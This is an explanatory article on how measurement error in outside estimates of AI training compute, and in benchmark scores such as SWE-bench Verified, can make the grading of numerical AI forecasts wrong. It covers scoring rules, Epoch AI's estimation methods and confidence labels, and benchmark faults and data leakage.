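# Measurement error in AI compute estimates and the scoring of forecasts under tolerance

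## Why a forecast can be marked wrong when the measurement is at fault

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are often numerical, such as how much computation developers will use to train a model, how fast algorithms will improve, or what score the best system will reach on a test. Graders score these forecasts against what happened, but nobody outside the developer may know the exact figure, so they use an estimate instead. The clearest case is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). When the developer does not publish this number, analysts estimate it from what they can learn about chips, training time and data. An error in that estimate can give a good forecast a bad mark, or the reverse.

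Suppose forecasters are asked whether a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP will be published by a given date. At the deadline, the developer of the largest model has disclosed nothing about its training, and the only available figure is an outside estimate of 8 × 10^26 FLOP. This is below the threshold, so the question resolves No, and a forecaster who gave 70% to Yes scores poorly. If the developer in fact used 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, the question should have resolved Yes, and the forecaster's poor score is due to the error in the estimate.

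The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 operations before June 2027, with outside estimates as the fallback if developers make no statement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of "nearly an octillion" (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a speculation that Anthropic trained its Mythos model with around 10^27 FLOP, though its author could find no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Both figures are approximate and close to the threshold, so measurement error could decide how the question resolves.

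### True value, recorded value, resolution

The true value, the recorded value and the resolution are easy to confuse. The true value is the amount of compute the developer actually used, 1.2 × 10^27 in the example. The recorded value is the figure given by a database, paper or developer, 8 × 10^26. The resolution is the official answer used to score forecasts, in this case No. Measurement error is the difference between the true value and the recorded value. The question's rules determine how the recorded value leads to a resolution, and they can introduce separate problems, for instance when two databases disagree and the rules name only one of them.

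Statisticians who work on weather forecasts have dealt with the same problem for longer. In *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, Naveau and Bessac (2018) distinguish the unobserved truth, x, from the data used to check the forecast, y, and treat this distinction as fundamental. They warn that the forecast that scores better against y can score worse against x, so a grader who relies on y may pick the worse forecast.

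Even a careful analyst can make an error as large as the one in the example. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a widely used database of AI models, describes how analysts multiply chip-time by the chips' peak speed and then by utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips deliver in practice. Utilization is typically 30–50% in large training runs. If the analyst assumed 30% and the run achieved 45%, the estimate would be 8 × 10^26 instead of the true 1.2 × 10^27.

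### Errors as factors

The estimate is a product, so an error in one input changes the result by the same factor. Analysts therefore express compute errors as factors ("within a factor of 3") rather than as plus or minus some number of FLOP. An error of 10^26 FLOP would be trivial for one model but larger than the total training compute of another.

A factor of 3 around 8 × 10^26 gives a range from about 2.7 × 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^27. Measured in FLOP the range is lopsided, reaching three times as far up as down. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, where one unit is an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), it is symmetric: the record sits at 26.90 and the range extends 0.48 either way. Naveau and Bessac make a similar move for rainfall, which can't be negative either, and model the record as the true value times a random factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

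log(recorded value) = log(true value) + error

The ordinary tools for additive error then apply, most usefully the standard deviation. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the standard deviation is the half-width of the 90% interval, in orders of magnitude, divided by 1.645. Epoch AI's confidence labels correspond to 90% intervals of roughly a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, which are half-widths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

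| 90% interval, either way | Half-width (orders of magnitude) | Standard deviation | Chance that the true value is at least 10^27 when the record is 8 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of about 3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 37% |
| Factor of 10 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 44% |
| Factor of about 31 | 1.5 | 0.91 | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the distance between the record and the threshold, which is log(10/8) = 0.097 orders of magnitude. Dividing this by the standard deviation of 0.30 puts the threshold 0.32 standard deviations above the record, and a normal distribution has 37% of its probability beyond that point. The calculation assumes that errors are normal on the log scale and centred on the record, and that the grader knows nothing else about the model. Under those assumptions, No has more than one chance in three of being the wrong answer, even with the narrowest of the three intervals.

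A recorded estimate can fall below a threshold that the true value exceeds. If the true value is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and the estimation method has a standard deviation of 0.30 in log10 units, about 40% of the estimates it could produce would fall below 10^27 FLOP.

### Random and shared error

The effect of these errors over many questions depends on whether they are independent. Suppose analysts estimate the compute of 25 models, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.30 in log10 units. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the error in the average logarithm has a standard deviation of only 0.30/√25 = 0.06, a factor of about 1.15. Averaging over more models would reduce this random error further.

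Suppose instead that the analysts assumed 40% utilization for all 25 models and the developers achieved 50%. Every estimate, and therefore the average, would be too low by a factor of 1.25. Adding a hundred more models with the same error would not correct the average. An error of this size would make a true value of 10^27 appear as 8 × 10^26.

Most sets of estimates contain both shared and random error. If a standard deviation of 0.30 for a single record is made up of 0.20 from assumptions shared by all the records and 0.23 specific to each, the average over 25 models has a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.23²/25), or about 0.21. Treating all of the error as random would give 0.06. Utilization is one shared assumption, and the estimation method can be another. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI imputes the compute of language models from benchmark scores, and a bias in that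 procedure would affect every model it covers.

In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Vladimir_Nesov, a LessWrong commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, had estimated 3 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4.x. Nesov then revised the assumptions behind that estimate, using 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, lower chip utilization, and 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120. In the same comment, Nesov lowered a separate guess about a model expected in 2027 from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27, with the same change of number format. The two guesses had depended on a common assumption, so they were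 not separate pieces of evidence. McCandlish did not say which models fell below 10^26, so the revision for Opus 4.x remains an inference.

In a batch of threshold questions, random errors in the compute estimates flip some answers from Yes to No and others from No to Yes. If the estimates are all too low, the errors flip answers only from Yes to No, which consistently helps the scores of forecasters who expected less compute.

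### Kinds of forecast and how to score them

A forecaster can answer a question about compute in several forms. A point forecast is a single figure, such as "the largest model will have used 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP". A threshold forecast is the probability that the value will reach a given level, such as 70% for 10^27 FLOP. A distribution forecast spreads probability over all possible values. For example, a forecaster's distribution might be normal on the log10 scale, with mean 27.1 and standard deviation 0.2. This distribution is centred on the point forecast above and puts 69% of its probability above 10^27 FLOP, so all three forecasts express nearly the same opinion.

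A point forecast can be graded by its distance from the outcome. The other two need a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review the standard ones in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the question resolves No and (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it resolves Yes.

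The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the outcome. With natural logarithms, the same 70% forecast for Yes scores ln 0.3 = −1.20 on a No and ln 0.7 = −0.36 on a Yes. Higher scores are better here. Waghmare and Ziegel reverse the sign, so lower is better, but the ranking is unchanged. The log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gave 99% to Yes gets −4.6 when the question resolves No, so a mistaken resolution lowers the scores of confident forecasters most.

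The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a whole distribution. It is the Brier score for "will the value be at or below this line?" added up over every possible line, and lower is better. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an outcome x, it reduces to

CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (x − μ)/σ

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Against the recorded value, x = 26.90, so z = −0.98 and the CRPS is 0.2 × (0.665 + 0.491 − 0.564) = 0.118, in orders of magnitude.

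Here is the same opinion graded against the truth and against the record:

| Forecast | Measure | Against the true value, 1.2 × 10^27 | Against the recorded value, 8 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1.26 × 10^27 | Distance in orders of magnitude | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Threshold, 70% | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Threshold, 70% | Log score (higher is better) | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Distribution | CRPS (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.12 |

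Every measure gets worse, but the error affects them differently. The CRPS changes by at most the error in the outcome, which is 0.18 orders of magnitude here. The threshold scores stay the same until the recorded value crosses the threshold, then jump. Recorded values of 0.99 × 10^27 and 1.01 × 10^27 are indistinguishable as measurements, but one gives the 70% forecast a Brier score of 0.49 and the other gives it 0.09.

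Waghmare and Ziegel call a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasters can get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, log score and CRPS all qualify. For example, someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse. If forecasts were scored by the plain distance between probability and outcome, the same person would do best by reporting 100%.

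If the grader uses the recorded value as the outcome, a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their honest beliefs about the record. In the example, the forecaster's uncertainty about the true value has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the estimation error has one of 0.30, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.30²) = 0.36. This lowers the probability of reaching 10^27 from 69% for the true value to 61% for the recorded value. A forecaster who understands the resolution source should therefore report 61%, and a reader who takes that as the probability for the true value will misread the forecast.

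### Where tolerance can enter

It seems only fair to make some allowance for measurement error, which can be done in the reported figure, the wording of the question, or the score.

The tolerance in a reported figure describes the uncertainty in the evidence. An analyst who publishes "8 × 10^26, within a factor of 3" has told readers that 10^27 is well inside the plausible range. But a question with a threshold of 10^27 still resolves No if only the central figure is used to resolve it.

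The question's wording can take that information into account, either by counting any recorded value of at least 5 × 10^26 as a Yes or by leaving the question unresolved when the interval contains the threshold. With the lower cutoff, the running example resolves Yes, but a recorded value of 4.9 × 10^26 now narrowly misses, as 9.9 × 10^26 did before. Under either rule, forecasters at least know the terms before they answer.

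Tolerance in scoring is applied after the question resolves. For a point forecast, the grader can accept any answer within a set range of the recorded value. With a tolerance of a factor of 3, a forecast of 1.26 × 10^27 counts as correct when the record is 8 × 10^26. Giving full marks for near misses is riskier with probabilities, because forecasters can then score better by reporting something other than what they believe. The alternative is to adjust the scoring formula for the known size of the measurement error, as weather researchers already do. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses two reference records of the weather that disagree, and corrects its scores by treating each record in turn as the truth.

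## How training compute is estimated and how large the errors are

To correct a score for measurement error, a grader must know the size of the error, which for training compute depends on how the analyst obtained the figure. When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the number into its database. Otherwise, its analysts can estimate compute from the hardware used, count the operations implied by the model's size and training data, or infer compute from benchmark scores. They prefer counting operations when the developer has published enough detail, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess about utilization. They use benchmark scores when the developer has disclosed little else.

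### Hardware accounting

Epoch AI illustrates the hardware method (chip-time × peak speed × utilization) with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform at most 125 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilization of 30%, the estimate is

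2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Only the chip-time came from OpenAI. The 16-bit format is inferred from the date and the company's size, and 30% is a typical value for utilization. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

If utilization is within the usual range of 30–50%, an analyst who assumes 39%, the middle of the range on a log scale, will be wrong by a factor of at most 1.3. The number format can matter more, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. MedBERT, a language model for medical records, was reported to have trained for a week on one V100. The format was not reported, nor was whether training used the chip's dedicated matrix hardware, and Epoch AI estimates that these unknowns could change the result by a factor of 4.

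The usual range for utilization is open to question. In an analysis of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumed only 15–35% for pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. It assumed 5–20% for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces what succeeded. The model spends much of that stage generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. An analyst who assumed 40% for a reinforcement learning run that achieved 10% would overestimate its compute by a factor of four.

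For many large models, even the figures for chip-time are second-hand. According to leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited by the AI publication Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 × 10^12 operations per second, so 95 days at full speed on all the chips would come to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the leak if utilization was about 33%. At 50% utilization, the same chips and days would give 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The leak could also be wrong about the number of chips, and the later steps of the calculation would not correct that error.

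### Counting operations

Counting avoids the question of how fast the chips ran. When a language model processes a token (a word or piece of a word), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

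training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trained on the data more than once, each pass counts. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Epoch AI lists.

The formula is an approximation, but a good one for large models. Epoch AI also estimates the training compute of the network in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, by adding up the operations in each layer. A forward pass takes 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token, and training covered 7.5 × 10^9 tokens, so the total is 3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9, or 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula, applied to all 210 million parameters, gives 9.5 × 10^18. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables that turn words into numbers. Looking up an entry takes no arithmetic,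 and without those parameters the formula gives 6.7 × 10^18. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the tables hold only a small share of them.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The analyst should therefore count only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. If one parameter in eight is active, using the total would overstate compute by a factor of eight.

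Differences in units can also cause errors. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and some papers report the number of these steps. Epoch AI counts each step as two FLOP, so anyone who copies a paper's figure without converting it will record half the compute.

The remaining error is small when the parameter and token counts are published, but it can grow quickly otherwise, because analysts often infer the token count from the parameter count. If they assume a fixed ratio of r tokens per parameter, they estimate that a model with N active parameters was trained on rN tokens. Its estimated compute is then 6rN², so an estimate of N that is too high by a factor of 2 makes the compute estimate too high by a factor of 4.

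Vladimir_Nesov's guesses about Claude Opus 4.x, in the reply to backslashN, show the effect. Nesov first guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which the formula converts to 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The revised guess of 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate fell by a factor of 4.2, although neither input changed by more than a factor of 2, because halving the ratio reduces it by a factor of 2 and the smaller model reduces it by a further (650/450)², or 2.1.

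Nesov's revision was smaller when measured in hardware, from about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute to 25,000. The revised guess also assumes 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, and an H100 performs only about half as many 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI does not adjust for number format when it counts FLOP. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same time, at the same utilization, and have recorded values that differ by a factor of about two because one used 8-bit arithmetic and the other 16-bit.

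### Imputation from benchmark scores

Analysts at Epoch AI estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve relating score to the logarithm of compute, using models whose compute is known. They then read off the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score and take the median across benchmarks.

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are most precise near the middle of the S-curve that relates score to compute. The slope of a standard logistic curve at a score S is proportional to S(1 − S), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. A one-point error in the score therefore moves the estimate about five times as far, in orders of magnitude, at 95% as at 50%. Benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered are thus of little use for estimating those models' compute.

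Epoch AI tested the method by fitting the curves without some of the models whose compute it knew, then imputing those models' compute from their scores. In one test, it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
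| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. A standard deviation is more convenient for a scoring formula. The root-mean-square error of these seven results is 0.36 orders of magnitude, which gives a 90% interval of about a factor of 4 in either direction if the errors are normally distributed on a log scale.

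That is probably optimistic for the models where the method is most needed. The largest model in the test used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so estimates for larger models are extrapolations. All the test models also came from developers who disclosed their compute, and companies that keep theirs secret may train more efficiently. Epoch AI tried to allow for this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It still declined to impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released that model later than the others, and improved algorithms would have made its compute look larger than it was.

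The method fails entirely for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They use extra compute when they answer, and much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks.

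A curve fitted to older models would attribute those 22 extra points to more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. If so, the curve could overstate a reasoning model's compute by about the same factor. Epoch AI therefore gives no compute figure for o1 or o3.

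### Confidence labels and the 10^25 list

Epoch AI attaches a label to each database entry according to how much the analyst had to assume.

| Label | 90% bounds | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of about 3 | The developer reported the details, or the only assumption is a mild one | Utilization unknown, but probably 30–50% |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Further details are ambiguous | MedBERT's number format |
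| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | The estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs | GPT-4 |

The labels are coarse. Confident covers both figures that the developer published and figures that depend on a guess at utilization, though neither kind is likely to be wrong by close to a factor of 3. Each label also applies to three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size) and reflects the most uncertain of them. A model with well-documented compute but a very uncertain dataset size can therefore be labeled Speculative. A grader who needs an error for compute alone should read the notes on the entry before converting its label into a standard deviation.

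A separate Epoch AI page lists publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, up to about mid-2025. Epoch's analysts found 33 by searching recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads. The page uses different labels and marks 9 models as High-precision, 14 as Low-precision and 10 as Speculative. GPT-4 is the documentation's example of a Speculative estimate but is labeled Low-precision here, so the two sets of labels don't correspond directly.

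Only one of the 33 entries, Inflection-2, uses a total compute figure that the developer reported directly. Eight have no numerical estimate. The analysts reasoned that the video generators Sora and Veo outperformed a model trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP and that their developers had plenty of chips.

Inflection-2.5 shows how much judgement an entry can involve. Its developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 if GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25. That is below the threshold, but Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 because it assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. The assumption is sensible, but it would have been unnecessary if the GPT-4 estimate had been 20% higher, because 40% of that figure is also about 1.0 × 10^25.

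The analysts believed another 22 models were under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule them out, either because the confidence interval included the threshold or because they had too little information to make an estimate. Based on this list, a question about how many models had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 would resolve at 33, though the true number could be well above that, or somewhat below it if some listed models fell short.

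### Disagreement over what to count

Even people who know everything about a training run can report different compute figures for it, because they may count different things. Epoch AI includes the compute of any pretrained model that the developer started from, and records fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate column. It excludes the experiments that preceded the final run, although these can use substantial compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

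Whether an estimate included reinforcement learning used to make almost no difference. Most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training (everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning), so leaving out post-training changed the total by about 1%. That changed from late 2024, as developers found ways to make much more post-training worthwhile. If an analyst knows only that a model's reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much compute as its pre-training, the total could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3 times the pre-training compute. This adds more uncertainty than utilization usually does. A forecaster who took "training compute" to mean pre-training alone could be off by a factor of 3 even if they estimated the pre-training compute perfectly.

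Compute for synthetic data is harder to account for. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute used to train the large one. There is no natural answer, and the choice could easily affect the total more than any other item.

### Two figures for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI also estimates, on its page about OpenAI's compute spending, that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days to train the model (both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile). The evidence includes satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The page converts these inputs into dollars, but the method described above can also convert them into FLOP.

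The middle of each range on a log scale is about 63,000 chips and 122 days. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and the middle of the usual utilization range is 39%, so

63,000 × 122 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.39 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Because the estimate is a product, the errors in its factors add on a logarithmic scale. In orders of magnitude, the ranges imply standard deviations of 0.16 for the number of chips, 0.10 for the days and 0.07 for utilization. If the three errors are independent, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(0.16² + 0.10² + 0.07²), or 0.20, and the 90% interval runs from about 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.4 × 10^26. Most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the number of chips.

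The hardware estimate is four times the listed figure of 6.4 × 10^25, which falls far outside the hardware estimate's interval. With the lower utilization range of 15–35%, the central estimate drops to 1.5 × 10^26 and the interval reaches down to 6.6 × 10^25, still just above the listed figure. But the listed figure was imputed from benchmark scores, and imputation can be wrong by a factor of 5, so the true value could be as high as 3.2 × 10^26. The two figures are therefore compatible given the error in both, and the difference in method is the most likely reason for the gap. Imputation estimates how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach the same benchmark scores. If GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than other models did, imputation would underestimate its compute.

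The hardware figure deserves more weight because it is based on physical evidence about this model. Both figures put GPT-4.5 safely above 10^25 FLOP, but only the hardware figure puts it above 10^26. The 10^25 list has only two entries above that level, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, so GPT-4.5 would be the third.

We can sometimes be more confident about which of two models used more training compute than about how much either used. Epoch AI says the exact amounts for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are uncertain, but that GPT-4.5 very likely used more. It argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5 and didn't have the time or data to scale the post-training up to GPT-4.5's level.

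### Claude models and Anthropic's disclosure

Developers occasionally disclose enough to check outside estimates. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of 2026's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP seems to allow such a check. Faisal reports that Kaplan's article repeats the statement, and backslashN quotes the article as adding that many of the models used "considerably less".

The claim, as Nesov quotes it in reply to backslashN, concerns "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier, but it doesn't name them. It doesn't cover models released before 2026 or the three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026, that 机器之心 describes from Anthropic's charts. Because the claim covers only "most" of the year's releases, a few could have come from much larger runs. Small, cheap models such as Haiku 5.5 also count toward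 the majority.

Epoch AI's estimates for Claude therefore remain largely untested. It lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 5.0 × 10^25, all below Anthropic's threshold. Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, is above the threshold, but Anthropic released it in 2025. The Opus 4 estimate is also the weakest of the four. Epoch's analysts inferred a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 from the probable scale of earlier models and recorded a value towards the top of it.

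The disclosure bears more directly on guesses about the 2026 models. Nesov concluded that some Opus models probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, most likely versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. Nesov also thought the statement was consistent with higher figures for Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. The disclosure does not rule out the speculation that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, because "most" allows exceptions, but it makes that figure somewhat less plausible, since Anthropic says that outsiders tend to guess too high.

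According to backslashN, Anthropic confirmed on Twitter that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is less certain how Anthropic counts synthetic data, or a model that continues from an earlier model's training. Nesov suspects that several recent Claude models are such continuations. Under Epoch AI's rule, a continuation's total includes the compute of the model it started from. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's figure as the compute for a single training run, which might exclude the earlier model's compute.

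Anthropic also had a reason to publish the number. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. Showing that leading models fall below the existing threshold supports its case for a lower one. This doesn't suggest the statement is false, but it may explain why Anthropic disclosed only an upper limit. A forecaster can use the limit to rule out high values for most of the models, but not to estimate how far below it they are.

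### What developers can measure

Anthropic could presumably have given exact figures. A developer knows its model's parameter count, token count and number format, and it can log utilization during training. It therefore avoids most of the main uncertainties in an outside estimate. The remaining questions are about what to count, such as interrupted runs and the compute used to generate data.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on how providers should work out this total, which must include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data for training. The total can therefore exceed an outside estimate of the final training run even if both are correct. Providers may use hardware records or count operations, as long as they judge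 the result to be accurate within 30%. They notify the Commission when they reach the threshold, so the figure need not become public.

A 30% margin around a reported 10^25 FLOP gives a range from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, so the top is less than twice the bottom. The top of the range is about ten times the bottom for an outside estimate labeled Confident, and a hundred times for one labeled Likely.

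A larger margin of error leaves more models in doubt. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP, 25 have a numerical estimate. If those estimates were accurate to within 30%, six of the 25 would be too close to the threshold to classify as above or below it. If they all merited the Confident label, the database's highest rating, 14 would be too close to classify.

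## How far benchmark scores can be trusted as outcomes

A benchmark is a set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it completes correctly. The score also depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, luck in the particular run, faults in the tasks and the software around the model. These factors cause errors of about one percentage point to more than thirty. Scores still look more reliable than compute estimates, because anyone with access to the model and the benchmark can repeat the measurement.

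### Sampling error

Suppose a model completes 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%. If the tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score across such samples, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Small benchmarks are much less precise. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, has only 40 tasks, so a score of 80% on it has a standard error of 6.3 points.

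Whether the choice of problems introduces an error depends on the question. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. If the question is about the best score on SWE-bench Verified, only those 500 problems matter, so choosing them introduces no error. If the question uses the score as a stand-in for how well AI can fix software, the true value is the success rate on the larger pool of problems, and the 1.8-point error applies in full.

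Now suppose a second model completes 385 of the same 500 tasks, or 77%. If each model had faced its own random sample, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.77 × 0.23/500), or 2.6 points, and a 3-point lead could easily be luck. But tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the sampling error cancels when both face the same tasks. If the first model alone completes a share b of the tasks, and the second alone completes a share c, the difference is b − c and its standard error is

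√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

If 25 tasks were completed only by the first model and 10 only by the second, b is 0.05, c is 0.02 and the standard error is 1.2 points. The same 3-point lead is now 2.6 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.2 in the unpaired calculation. A grader needs the task-by-task results to calculate this, and must use the larger unpaired standard error if the developers published only totals.

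### Variation between runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. OpenAI identified 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. If o3 always solved the other 362, its score could vary only on those 138. A task adds the most variation when the model has an even chance of solving it, so the standard deviation of a single run's score is at most √(138 × 0.25)/500, or 1.2 percentage points. Averaging eight runs would reduce that limit to 0.4 points.

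The binomial standard error of 1.8 points already includes the variation between runs, because it covers both the choice of tasks and the luck of one attempt at each. A grader who added the two would count that variation twice. For a question about the score on a fixed set of tasks, only the variation between runs matters. This variation also biases any "best so far" figure upward, since the highest score is likely to have benefited from luck.

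### Faulty and leaked tasks

Extra runs don't correct a faulty test. SWE-bench Verified accepts a solution only if it passes a set of hidden tests. Many of these tests check that the software's existing features still work, but those written for the original human fix can reject good solutions. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation that isn't in the problem description, so a solution that does the same job under another name fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 solved inconsistently, and that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material faults. In 49 of those 82, the tests enforced details that the description left open, and in 26 they checked for features that weren't in it.

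A model that failed all 82 problems could score at most 83.6%, however good it was. The audit also looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it will have missed most of the tests that are too lenient and let wrong solutions through.

Leaked solutions raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced parts of an original fix or problem description. If all 31 solutions came from GPT-5.2's training data, leakage added 6.2 points to its score. Leakage may also have raised its score on ordinary tasks, where it is harder to detect.

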